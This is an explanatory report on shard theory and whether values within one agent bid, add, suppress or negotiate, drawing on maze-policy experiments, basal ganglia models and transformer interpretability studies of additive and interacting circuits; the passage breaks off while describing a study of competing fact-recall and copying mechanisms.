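# Negotiation, competition and coalitions among values inside a single agent

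## Background: values, shards and neural networks

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The simplest theories give each agent a single goal, while others explain its behavior as the combined result of several influences that can push toward different actions. Proponents of the latter borrow terms from politics and economics, describing values inside one agent as competing, negotiating, voting or forming coalitions. It is unclear how many of these terms fit artificial agents.

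Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Another group, led by Lauro Langosco, had trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, each with cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues ran it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others it headed instead for the top-right corner, near where the cheese had been during training, and in some it reached neither.

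Most of these mazes contain a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. In about 5,000 runs with such a square, the researchers predicted the mouse's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which would be unexpected if the mouse responded only to walking distance. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese.

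Eleven percentage points is a real gain, but a single scoring rule that includes distances as inputs could produce the same choices. Better evidence for separate circuits comes from inside the network. About halfway through, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) track the position of the cheese. The researchers overwrote those channels with numbers from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that parts of the network mostly carry the location of the cheese. However, the team identified such circuits for only one of the two goals, and finding them does not show how the network combines the cheese and corner goals into one decision.

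### Reinforcement learning and credit assignment

The maze network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and sometimes receives a reward (a number, here +10 for reaching the cheese). Training uses these rewards to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does. The mouse's policy takes in a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and gives a probability to each of five actions (the four moves and standing still). The network's weights, several million adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities it gives for each picture.

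Reward usually comes only after many steps. By the time the mouse finds the cheese, some of its steps have been useful and others have not, and the training procedure has to determine which to encourage. Credit assignment is the process of tracing a reward back to the computations that came before it and adjusting the weights accordingly. The resulting change in the agent, called reinforcement, makes those computations more likely to run again in similar circumstances.

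Credit assignment does not depend on what the designers intended. In Langosco's training mazes, a path to the cheese was also a path to the upper right, so the same rewards probably strengthened both the tendency to seek cheese and the tendency to go to the upper right, and nothing in training separated the two.

AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes an agent's internal workings but need not become the agent's goal. He gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, credit assignment picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, and those thoughts come more readily next time. They might be about the friends or how close the pizza shop is, and need not be about reward.

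### How a shard grows

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, developed this picture into an account of what values are. The central essay, by Quintin Pope and Turner, is primarily about humans and follows a baby who likes juice.

A baby starts with some reflexes and reward circuitry that responds to sugar. One day its flailing hand closes on a juice pouch, the pouch ends up in its mouth, and the sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever computations were active just before, including something like "pouch in front of me, so reach". The baby is then a little more likely to reach the next time a pouch appears in front of it.

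This first rule doesn't help when the pouch is behind the baby. But if the baby happens to turn around and sees the pouch, the rule applies and the baby gets juice. Credit assignment can then strengthen turning and crawling too, in situations similar to those where they led to juice. Later behavior therefore builds on earlier behavior, because turning around would not have led to juice if the baby had not already learned to grab the pouch.

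Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next, and in doing so it builds a world model, an internal picture that includes things out of sight. The thought of a pouch in the kitchen can now activate the juice-related circuits, even when no pouch is visible. Some of these circuits favor plans that lead to juice according to the world model. Such plans find more juice than wandering about does, so reinforcement strengthens these circuits further. A later forum post, *shard theory is it true for humans*, summarizes the same progression from grabbing at the pouch, to moving around to find it, to modelling where it might be.

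Pope and Turner call the result a juice-shard. A shard is a set of context-activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement events. A value is an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. The juice-shard produces one such value, a push toward juice when juice is nearby or comes to mind, which Pope and Turner describe as a bid for certain plans. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner was a postdoc, uses "shard" more loosely, for the influence itself. In its example, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. Eventually the friend's presence is enough to make another outing more likely.

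The definition of a shard does not specify how similar two reinforcement events must be for their products to count as one shard, so nobody can yet count the shards in a network. The theory also has a modest and an ambitious version. The forum wiki's entry on *shard theory* starts with the modest one, in which reinforced circuits become easier for similar inputs to trigger. It then suggests that large networks could contain shards intelligent enough to be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games with each other". The story of the baby gives some support to the first claim but hardly any to the second, because nothing in it requires a shard to represent other shards or anticipate what they will do.

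### Values and utility functions

The usual alternative to this picture comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An expected utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that a given action leads to it, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

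Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to reaching the cheese, 4 to reaching the corner and 0 to anything else. If the path to the cheese succeeds half the time and the path to the corner always succeeds, the expected values are 5 and 4, so the agent goes for the cheese. If the chance of reaching the cheese drops to 30%, the expected values become 3 and 4, so the agent goes to the corner.

An agent whose behavior varies with circumstances may therefore still have a utility function. In the example, the choice flips while the utilities stay the same. A value in the shard theorists' sense differs because its influence comes and goes. The juice-shard is inactive most of the time and does not rank all possible states of the world. When active, it influences the decision directly rather than through a shared evaluation of outcomes.

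Daniel Filan introduced his 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP by asking whether advanced AI will look like a ruthless, coherent optimizer of utility or like a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. The two can overlap, because an agent with several learned values can still make choices that a single scale describes rather well.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to seek an object of a particular shape and color, then trained most of them again with another object as the goal. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted one score per object, assuming that the wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably the agent picks the higher-scoring object. On pairs held back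 from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. Values for features of the first goal persisted after training on the second.

This is fairly strong evidence that a mixed training history can produce something close to a single ranking of objects. It is weaker evidence against context-dependent values, because each choice frequency is an average over 100 mazes. If an agent picked the red cross when the cross was close and the black ring otherwise, averaging would reduce its choices to one number per pair and hide the switching.

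### How a transformer produces an output

The maze networks are small image-processing networks. Most of the evidence on language models concerns a different design, the transformer. How a transformer produces its output matters a good deal for that evidence.

A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. These lists pass through a stack of layers (12 in small GPT-2), each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The other component, a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately.

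Neither kind of component replaces the list of numbers it receives. It computes a list of the same length and adds it on. The running total that results is the residual stream, and at the end of the stack it amounts to

final state = token's starting list + output of every head + output of every MLP.

A component in a later layer takes the total so far as its input, so its contribution can depend on what earlier components have added. For example, a late head can respond to an early head's output by adding something that counteracts it.

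The last step turns the final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, this conversion is linear, so researchers can split a logit into the amounts that individual heads and MLPs contributed to it. The split is exact only if they hold the rescaling fixed, because the rescaling depends on all the contributions together. Quite different processes can contribute to the same logit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the parallel use of dissimilar mechanisms as one way these models diverge from human cognition.

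Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If a model has three possible next words, "tea", "coffee" and "water", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Now let one more head add 1 to the logit of "coffee" and leave the others alone. The logits become 2, 2 and 0, and the probabilities 47%, 47% and 6%. "Tea" has lost 20 points although no component lowered its score. Probabilities have to sum to one, so support for one option always costs the others something, and a drop in an option's probability is no sign that any part of the network acted against it. One has to look at the logits to tell. (With only two options, softmax reduces to the rule that Brown and Young fitted to their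 agents, in which the gap between two scores sets the odds.)

All of this happens in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output with the weights fixed. A language model produces one token per pass, then runs again on the text with that token added.

### Seven relations between parts

Authors often describe much simpler processes as negotiation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values a language model expresses shift with the framing of the prompt. It says that the prompt and the model's reasoning "dynamically negotiate" with tendencies from training. That description includes no parties or offers, and a change in the model's inputs could explain the shift.

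In this report, a part is any component of an agent, such as a head, a circuit, a module or a shard, whether or not it has goals. A subagent is a part that has its own preferences over outcomes and acts on them. Only some of the relations below require subagents.

Parts add when each contributes its own amount to an option's score and the total determines the choice. For probabilities, this amounts to weighted multiplication, which statisticians call a logarithmic pool. One part suppresses another when it lowers that part's activity or the score of an option that part favors. Parts compete for training signal when reinforcing one leaves less for the other to gain. This competition happens during learning and may end before the agent faces a particular choice. Arbitration uses a fixed or learned rule to turn several modules' recommendations into one action. In bargaining, parties with different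 preferences agree on an outcome, taking into account what each would get without an agreement. Voting requires only a ballot from each part, which can be a favorite, a ranking or a set of scores, and a counting rule that picks the winner. A coalition is a group of parts whose joint effect or benefit differs from what they would have separately.

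## Bidding: how shards are said to influence a plan

Suppose the baby in Pope and Turner's essay has developed a second shard, which favors interacting with adults. A juice pouch lies on one side of the room and a friendly adult sits on the other. Both shards are active, but if the baby keeps switching direction, it reaches neither the juice nor the adult. Only reaching one of them leads to reward, so on Pope and Turner's account training gradually removes this dithering, and the baby ends up with a planner that produces one coherent plan.

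Pope and Turner use "bidding" to describe how several shards influence that plan. An active juice-shard fires in ways that, in the past, made the baby more likely to carry out plans leading to juice. In their terms, it bids for plans that involve juice according to the baby's world model, and perhaps against plans that don't. Bidding is defined by what worked during training, so the shard doesn't have to work out which bid would be most effective now.

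A bid can also be a memory that influences the plan, rather than a score. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to plan to get juice, reinforcement makes that memory more likely to recur in similar situations. Another influence might work better, but if it has never occurred, it has not been reinforced, so there is no particular reason to expect it.

In his AXRP interview, Pope said that values affect human planning by biasing which plans come to mind and then ranking those plans. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building first imagine firefighters rescuing her, not an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. They then rank the acceptable rescues by comparing them. Pope added that the results of such comparisons can also change a plan while it is still forming.

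### Sunk costs and the sweets aisle

Pope and Turner use bidding to explain the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a project because of what they have already put into it, even though they can't recover it. The currently active shards support the plan under way, or the person would be doing something else. Those shards keep bidding for the plan, while shards that might favor an alternative are mostly inactive. Pope and Turner's "coalition" here is just the set of active shards that favor the same plan, with no agreement between them. The explanation covers persistence in general, but it would need something more to explain why people persist longer when they have spent more.

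Their other example is a shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle. The shopper's world model predicts that the sight of sweets would activate a sweets-shard, which would then bid for buying some. The shards involved in planning therefore bid for a route around the aisle, so the sweets-shard stays inactive and makes no bid for them to outbid. If this happens often, the sweets-shard also misses the reinforcement it would have received, which is a kind of competition during training. Some part of the shopper has to predict what another part will do, which takes considerably more than a reflex.

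Some proponents go further and claim that shards can bid against plans that would eliminate them. In the simpler version, someone who loves their family rejects a change that would make them hate it, because they predict that they would then make the family unhappy. The shard responds only to that predicted effect. In the more ambitious version, the world model includes the person's own traits, and a shard bids directly against plans that would remove it. For example, someone might want to keep a personality trait simply because it is theirs. A crippling fear of spiders apparently lacks this protection, since people go to therapy to get rid of it. These are interpretations of everyday behavior, and a theory without shards could probably explain most of that behavior too.

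Pope and Turner also limit the metaphor. In their account, shards are not full subagents, and most of them optimize only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, and a bacterium swims toward food. Both reliably bring about a result without comparing plans or modeling other systems' goals.

### Activation times bid

Pope and Turner don't specify how bids combine. A simple formula that fits their description multiplies each shard's bid by how active the shard is, then adds up the products:

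score(*plan*) = Σ activation of shard *i* in this context × bid of shard *i* for the plan, summed over all shards.

Bids against a plan are negative numbers. Suppose the juice shard bids 2 for getting the juice, the social shard bids 1 for going to the adult, and neither bids on the other's plan. If the juice is close and the adult is across the room, the activations might be 1 and 0.5. The scores are 2 and 0.5, and softmax gives the juice a probability of about 0.82. If the adult is close and smiling while the juice is far away, the bids stay the same, but the activations might be 0.3 and 1. The scores become 0.6 and 1, and the probability of juice falls to about 0.40.

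The formula covers how shards affect the ranking of plans, but not how they affect which plans come to mind, which Pope also described. One way to include this second effect is to multiply a plan's odds by how readily the planner proposes it. In the first case, the odds favor juice by about 4.5 to 1. If the planner proposes going to the adult three times as readily as going for the juice, the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1 and the probability of juice to 0.60. An observer who saw only the baby's choices could not tell whether the social shard had bid more or its plan had come up more often.

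The forum post *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* was an early attempt to quantify bids. It describes a hypothetical agent with one shard that favors doughnuts and another that favors being thin, and gives each shard bidding power that depends on the context.

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
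| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

The post doesn't specify how to combine bids when several contexts apply at once. With a doughnut in the room, another next door and a mirror on the wall, adding the numbers gives the doughnut shard 16 bids against 12, while multiplying them gives it 50 against 10. The post also suggests that a second doughnut should probably add less than the first, but gives no rule for how much less. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate how much the theory leaves unspecified rather than how any real agent works.

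### A contest with one winner

"Bid" can also suggest a winner-take-all auction, in which the highest bidder gets full control and the others get none, however close their bids were. In the example above, the baby would then always go for the juice in the first situation and always go to the adult in the second.

A sum and a contest can also favor different plans. Suppose the baby could carry the juice to the adult, and the juice-shard bids 1.8 for this plan while the social shard bids 0.9. With activations of 1 and 0.5, the contributions are as follows.

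| Plan | From the juice-shard | From the social shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the juice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Go to the adult | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carry the juice to the adult | 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

Carrying the juice over has the highest total, although neither shard's highest bid is for it. If the strongest single bid decides instead, the baby just gets the juice. Adding the bids is enough to produce a plan that looks like a compromise the shards have negotiated.

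The usual biological example of a contest comes from the lamprey, an eel-like fish whose ancestors split from the main vertebrate line about 560 million years ago. In popular accounts, regions of its brain submit bids for actions such as fleeing or mating, and the strongest bid gets access to the muscles. The contest takes place in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain. Some mechanism like this is likely, since an animal that tried to feed and flee at the same time would do neither well.

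Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia and its role in action selection*, described how the basal ganglia circuit works. Its output neurons fire constantly and inhibit the brainstem centers that control movement, which keeps programs such as swimming and feeding off by default. Other parts of the brain can excite neurons in the striatum, the circuit's input region. These striatal neurons inhibit the output neurons, which frees one of the movement centers to run its program. Dopamine affects how easily this happens. Too little makes movements hard to start, as in Parkinson's disease, and too much can set off involuntary ones.

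The evidence for default inhibition and selective release is strong, because the same arrangement appears in animals from lampreys to primates. There is less support for the rule that the strongest bid wins. Grillner and colleagues point out that an animal can walk and chew at the same time but can't turn both left and right, so something must give one behavior priority over another. They write that the mechanisms for doing this "remain to be understood", and that circuits further downstream could settle the choice between left and right.

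Models of the basal ganglia often assume something like a bid. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001) represents the tendency to select each action as a single number, its salience, so choosing an action reduces to choosing a signal. In *Basal ganglia model embedded in a robot*, Girard et al. used such a model to control a robot that had to "survive" in a laboratory by switching between several acts. They found that the model had adaptive properties that classical winner-take-all selection lacked, so even a model built to select actions need not work like a simple auction.

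*Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues more directly against the auction. The striatum has one pathway that promotes actions ("Go") and another that holds them back ("No"). If the winning action received only Go signals and every other action only No signals, the two pathways for an action should show opposite activity. Recordings instead show both pathways active for the same action. The chapter suggests that the basal ganglia adjust many movements at once and by degrees, and that the final selection happens further downstream. It describes the Go and No signals as votes for and against an action, which can go ahead despite many No votes if it has enough Go votes.

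This is closer to a sum of positive and negative bids than to a contest between them. However, the sum leaves out the amount of conflict, which the two pathways preserve. An action with 5 units of Go and 4 of No involves much more conflict than one with 1 unit of Go and none of No, but both have the same net total. Most of these recordings also concern movement, and it is uncertain how far the scheme extends to a choice between plans.

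### Strategic offers

A strategic bid is one that a party chooses based on what it expects the others to do. In the baby's first situation, the social shard contributes 0.5 and loses to the juice-shard's 2. If the social shard could act strategically, it might exaggerate its bid to more than 4, which at an activation of 0.5 would contribute more than 2 and put its plan ahead. Or it might support the juice plan now in exchange for the juice-shard's support later. Such a deal would require, among other things, shards that can represent each other and keep an agreement.

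Pope and Turner's essay gives little support to this reading for ordinary shards. Reinforcement could make a shard's bids larger over time, which might resemble exaggeration but would not involve predicting how other shards will respond. The sweets aisle example comes closest, because the planning shards do anticipate another shard's behavior, but the sweets-shard receives no offer to accept or refuse.

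Others have gone further than the original essay. The forum wiki's entry on *shard theory* offers negotiation games as a possible explanation of akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) and of changes in values after moral reflection. In the discussion below *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a commenter asks whether the assumption that shards are farsighted utility maximizers is what keeps the theory from explaining every behavior by a bid. The answer is "Basically, yes." This is hard to reconcile with thermostats and bacteria. The post itself is more cautious. It says that shards in humans might see each other's plans and make commitments, but that current reinforcement learning agents may not be advanced enough.

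Akrasia does not require negotiation. Someone who resolves at breakfast to avoid sweets but buys them in the afternoon could have the same bids all day, while the sight of sweets changes the shards' activations, as when the baby's probability of choosing juice fell from 0.82 to 0.40. Moral reflection is harder to explain by simply adding up bids. A person can give up a childhood habit after hearing one convincing argument, even though the old shard has years of reinforcement behind it and any new one has almost none. One proposed solution is a planner that reasons about the shards and looks for plans that satisfy as many of them as possible. The explanation would then depend mostly on the planner, and the theory does not settle whether the planner is a separate mechanism or is itself made of shards.

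The wording of Pope and Turner's definition best fits a model in which bids are summed. A bid raises the probability of some plans and may lower that of others, and several bids can affect the same plan. But Pope and Turner don't rule out a contest at the last step, and they don't specify how much weight each shard has or how the bids are combined.

Fabien Roger objected that shards explain little in this account. He compared the theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which one network component evaluates positions. He argued that replacing that component with "a bunch of shards" doesn't lead to predictions different from those of an ordinary neural network. The objection holds against the general claim that shards bid, since a large enough network could imitate almost any combination of bids. It is weaker against the formula with fixed bids. If the juice-shard's activation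 depends only on the juice, bringing the pouch closer should change the logarithm of the odds by the same amount wherever the adult is. In the example, raising that activation from 0.3 to 1 always adds 1.4. An arbitrary network need not follow this pattern.

The framework post proposes a broader test on an agent like the maze-solving mouse, with one shard for the cheese and another for the top-right corner. A shard model of the mouse would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the mouse's moves, or if the only function that did so just listed the mouse's move in every situation.

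## Summation: when influences only add

The simplest hypothesis about several influences on one decision is that they add, with each contributing the same amount whatever the others do. Anyone who claims that parts of a network negotiate has to show something that a sum can't explain, and sums can explain more than one might expect.

### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Suppose parts A and B contribute logits *a*(*o*) and *b*(*o*) to each option *o*. Acting alone, they would give the distributions

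A(*o*) = exp(*a*(*o*)) / *S* and B(*o*) = exp(*b*(*o*)) / *T*,

where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*, and *S* and *T* are the sums of these powers over all options. When both parts are active, the logit of *o* is *a*(*o*) + *b*(*o*). Since exp(*a* + *b*) = exp(*a*) × exp(*b*), the numerator of the softmax becomes *S* × A(*o*) × *T* × B(*o*). *S* and *T* are the same for every option, so they cancel, leaving

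P(*o*) = A(*o*) × B(*o*) / Σ A(*o′*) × B(*o′*), summed over all options *o′*.

Adding logits therefore multiplies the two distributions and rescales the result to sum to one.

Statisticians have two standard rules for pooling several distributions into one, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply both to parts of neural networks. For two parts with weights α and β, the rules are

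linear pool: P(*o*) = α × A(*o*) + β × B(*o*)

logarithmic pool: P(*o*) = A(*o*)^α × B(*o*)^β / *Z*,

where *Z* again makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights can't be negative and must themselves sum to one, so the linear pool averages probabilities and the logarithmic pool averages their logarithms.

A raw sum of logits does not require the weights to sum to one. It gives each part an exponent of 1, so the weights of two parts sum to 2. If A and B each give tea 80% and coffee 20%, either pool returns 80% for tea, because the average of two identical distributions is the same distribution. The raw sum multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.8 × 0.8 for tea and 0.2 × 0.2 for coffee, so tea gets 94% after normalizing. Lee and colleagues write that any additive split of a network's logits corresponds exactly to logarithmic pooling. With two parts, this holds if one doubles each part's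 logits before pooling them with weights of one half. The doubling makes the pool's members more confident than the original parts. In the bidding formula, the activations serve as the weights, and they need not sum to one either.

A network can thus be much more certain than any of its parts, even if the parts exchange nothing. The output alone isn't enough to identify the parts, because a logit of 3 gives the same probabilities whether it is the sum of 1 and 2 or of 5 and −2.

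### A compromise nobody negotiated

Now let the parts disagree about three drinks. Part A strongly favors tea, part B strongly favors coffee, and both find water acceptable.

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A alone | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Part B alone | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Raw sum of logits | 26% | 26% | 47% |

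Water has the highest sum although it is neither part's first choice, much as carrying the juice to the adult had the highest summed bid. Again, neither part's numbers depend on the other's. Water wins because multiplication penalizes any option that even one part rates very low, and each part gives the other's favorite only 5%.

Water ranks last under the linear pool, which is equivalent to picking one part at random, with odds given by the weights, and letting it decide. Lee and colleagues compare this to a random dictatorship. Choices that look like compromises are therefore some evidence about the scale on which influences combine, but poor evidence of negotiation.

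### Adding up facts

The best-known evidence for addition in language models concerns factual recall. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave models prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and examined which components raised the logit of "Italy". The 106 prompts covered ten relations, and most of the work used Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model. They used direct logit attribution, which splits each word's logit into the direct contributions of individual components, and they also split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from.

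Subject heads drew on "Colosseum" and raised the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads drew on "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, without singling out the right one. Mixed heads did both, and the MLPs raised many countries, much like the relation heads. Most of these mechanisms could not produce the answer alone. "Italy" scored highest because it received support both for its link to the Colosseum and for being a country.

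The model's errors fit this account. Among the candidates the researchers checked, the highest-ranked after "Italy" were "Albania", a country with no link to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which has the link but isn't a country. Subject heads also contributed when their information was useless. When the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one still raised the score for "basketball". One would expect less of this if the parts had coordinated on an answer.

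Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the score of the correct answer, differ in which other answers they raise, and together favor the correct answer even where individual components don't. They illustrate this with a model that has to recognize multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and "false" always gets 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score higher on "true" than on "false", although no circuit represents divisibility by 6.

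Components can affect each other under this definition. Chughtai and colleagues note that subject heads sometimes depend on the relation, because it affects which tokens they attend to, and that the MLPs may build on the output of the relation heads. Some of the additivity comes from the architecture, since every transformer adds its components' outputs. The researchers discovered how different the terms of the sum are and how little they often depend on each other. They kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten, and they did not measure how much each mechanism matters.

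The more recent *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads in a transformer trained on Sudoku-like puzzles. Each head covers certain rows, columns or boxes, lowering the logits of digits already present there and raising those of absent digits. When the researchers replaced the output of a head covering columns 4 to 6 with its average, the logits of illegal placements rose by 1.43, while those of control placements fell by 0.17. For a head covering rows 7 to 9, the logits rose by 1.69 and fell by 0.22, respectively. A digit has to fit its row, column and box, and adding up the heads' separate effects on each logit is a simple way to find one that does.

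A part's direct contribution can also be a misleading measure of its effect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied language models that write the wrong plus or minus sign in mathematical answers. Some late attention heads in Gemma, Google's open model, had a direct contribution of zero, yet removing them changed the wrong sign's lead over the correct one, because later MLPs processed their output. In 147 wrong answers about determinants, the wrong sign led by an average of 5.19 logits. Removing the most influential head reduced that lead by only 0.17, while removing a set of MLPs reduced it by about fifteen times as much. Researchers therefore have to remove a part, as well as measure its direct contribution, to find out what it does.

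### Remove one, remove the other, remove both

Removal also gives a test of whether two parts add. Researchers measure how far a score falls without A, without B, and without both. Then

interaction = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways parts can feed into a later part and name them after logic gates. Suppose the correct word leads by 5 logits when both parts are intact and by 0 when both are gone. If the parts only add, the interaction is zero, so the leads with each part alone sum to 5.

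| Gate | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER: each contributes its share | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AND: both are necessary | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |

In the OR case, removing one part at a time would make it seem that neither matters. Chen and colleagues report that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often link paths with different, necessary functions.

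Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, applied this test to small GPT-2. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Removing the circuit cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, and removing the other 118 heads cut it by 1.44. If these effects simply added, removing all 144 heads would cut the lead by 6.19 logits, but it cut the lead by only 3.68, an interaction of about −2.5. On 860 of 1,000 prompts, removing every head reduced the lead less than removing the circuit alone. The other heads increased the correct name's lead while the circuit was working and decreased it once the circuit was removed.

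Interactions in the same task can also make a joint effect larger than the sum of its parts. The circuit includes three "name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

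These results rule out pure addition only for this task. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, a 2024 paper, assigned a score to each of 64,512 weight vectors in GPT-2, and the scores accurately predicted how removing vectors changed the model's margin for the correct next word in short stories. Addition can approximate the effects of many small parts well and still fail badly for a few large groups.

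The result of the test depends on the scale. Suppose two parts each add 1 to the logit difference between two options. The favored option's probability is 88% with both parts, 73% with one and 50% with neither. Removing either part alone lowers the probability by 15 points, but removing both lowers it by 38, which is 8 more than the two separate drops combined. The parts therefore seem to interact, even though their logit contributions add exactly. The test should use logits when the question is whether logit contributions add.

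How additive a network looks also depends on what replaces the removed part, and a replacement that changes little can make the network look more additive than it is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different sentence. They ranked the heads by the effect of this replacement while the rest of the model processed the original sentence, and again while it processed the other one. Without interactions, the two rankings would be the same. The correlation between them was 0.92 when the other sentence only swapped the names, but 0.51 when no name in it appeared twice.

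### Interaction is still not bargaining

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a component's interaction with the rest of the network is zero if everything downstream adds their effects together. Transformers do more than add in at least three places. An attention head computes its weights by multiplying features of one token by features of another, so an earlier component can change which token the head takes information from. In an MLP, a unit that stays near zero until its input is large enough may respond to two contributions together but to neither alone. Many newer models also multiply one signal by another inside the MLP (gating). Normalization divides the residual stream by the spread of its numbers, so a component that doubles the spread halves every other component's contribution.

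Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the direct logit attribution of attention heads in small GPT-2 was off by 49% of the average true direct effect, because the method treats normalization's rescaling as fixed. They then replaced normalization with a fixed scaling, one layer at a time, retraining the model briefly after each step. The error fell to zero, and the models predicted text only slightly worse. The original error matters less for the factual recall results, because the rescaling multiplies a head's contributions to "Italy" and "Albania" by the same factor.

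Normalization doesn't explain the backup heads either. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much. The network's weights stay the same throughout, and these heads receive different inputs after the removal, so their behavior needn't involve a decision to step in for the missing head. Heads that help in one circuit and hurt in another needn't be changing sides either, since an amplifier also helps when the signal is right and hurts when it is wrong.

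Bargaining requires some interaction, because the parties have to respond to each other. If each of two parts contributed the same amount whatever the other did, and neither had influenced the other earlier in the network, they could not have bargained over that decision. But interaction alone doesn't show that bargaining took place. Two switches wired in series with a lamp form an AND gate, so the effect of each depends on the other, but switches have no preferences and can't make or refuse offers.

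Some interactions can be predicted with fairly simple arithmetic. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses a linear decomposition to score how strongly each component of a language model affects later attention heads and MLPs. The researchers then cut those connections and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, the correlation within a layer between the score and the drop in performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The calculation needed no assumptions about what any component prefers or what it would get without an agreement.

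## Suppression: circuits that push against each other in language models

Most of the parts that recalled facts about the Colosseum did so by raising the scores of words. Other parts of language models mainly lower scores, and some of them counteract what earlier parts added. Researchers have studied this most closely with prompts that assert something false, where the model can either repeat the falsehood or give the answer it learned in training.

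### Apple or Google

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small and the much larger Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One mechanism copies "Google" from the first sentence, while another recalls "Apple". They took 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a collection of true statements paired with false alternatives, intending to keep only those the model answered correctly without the false sentence. GPT-2 ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of prompts, and Pythia did so in about 70%.

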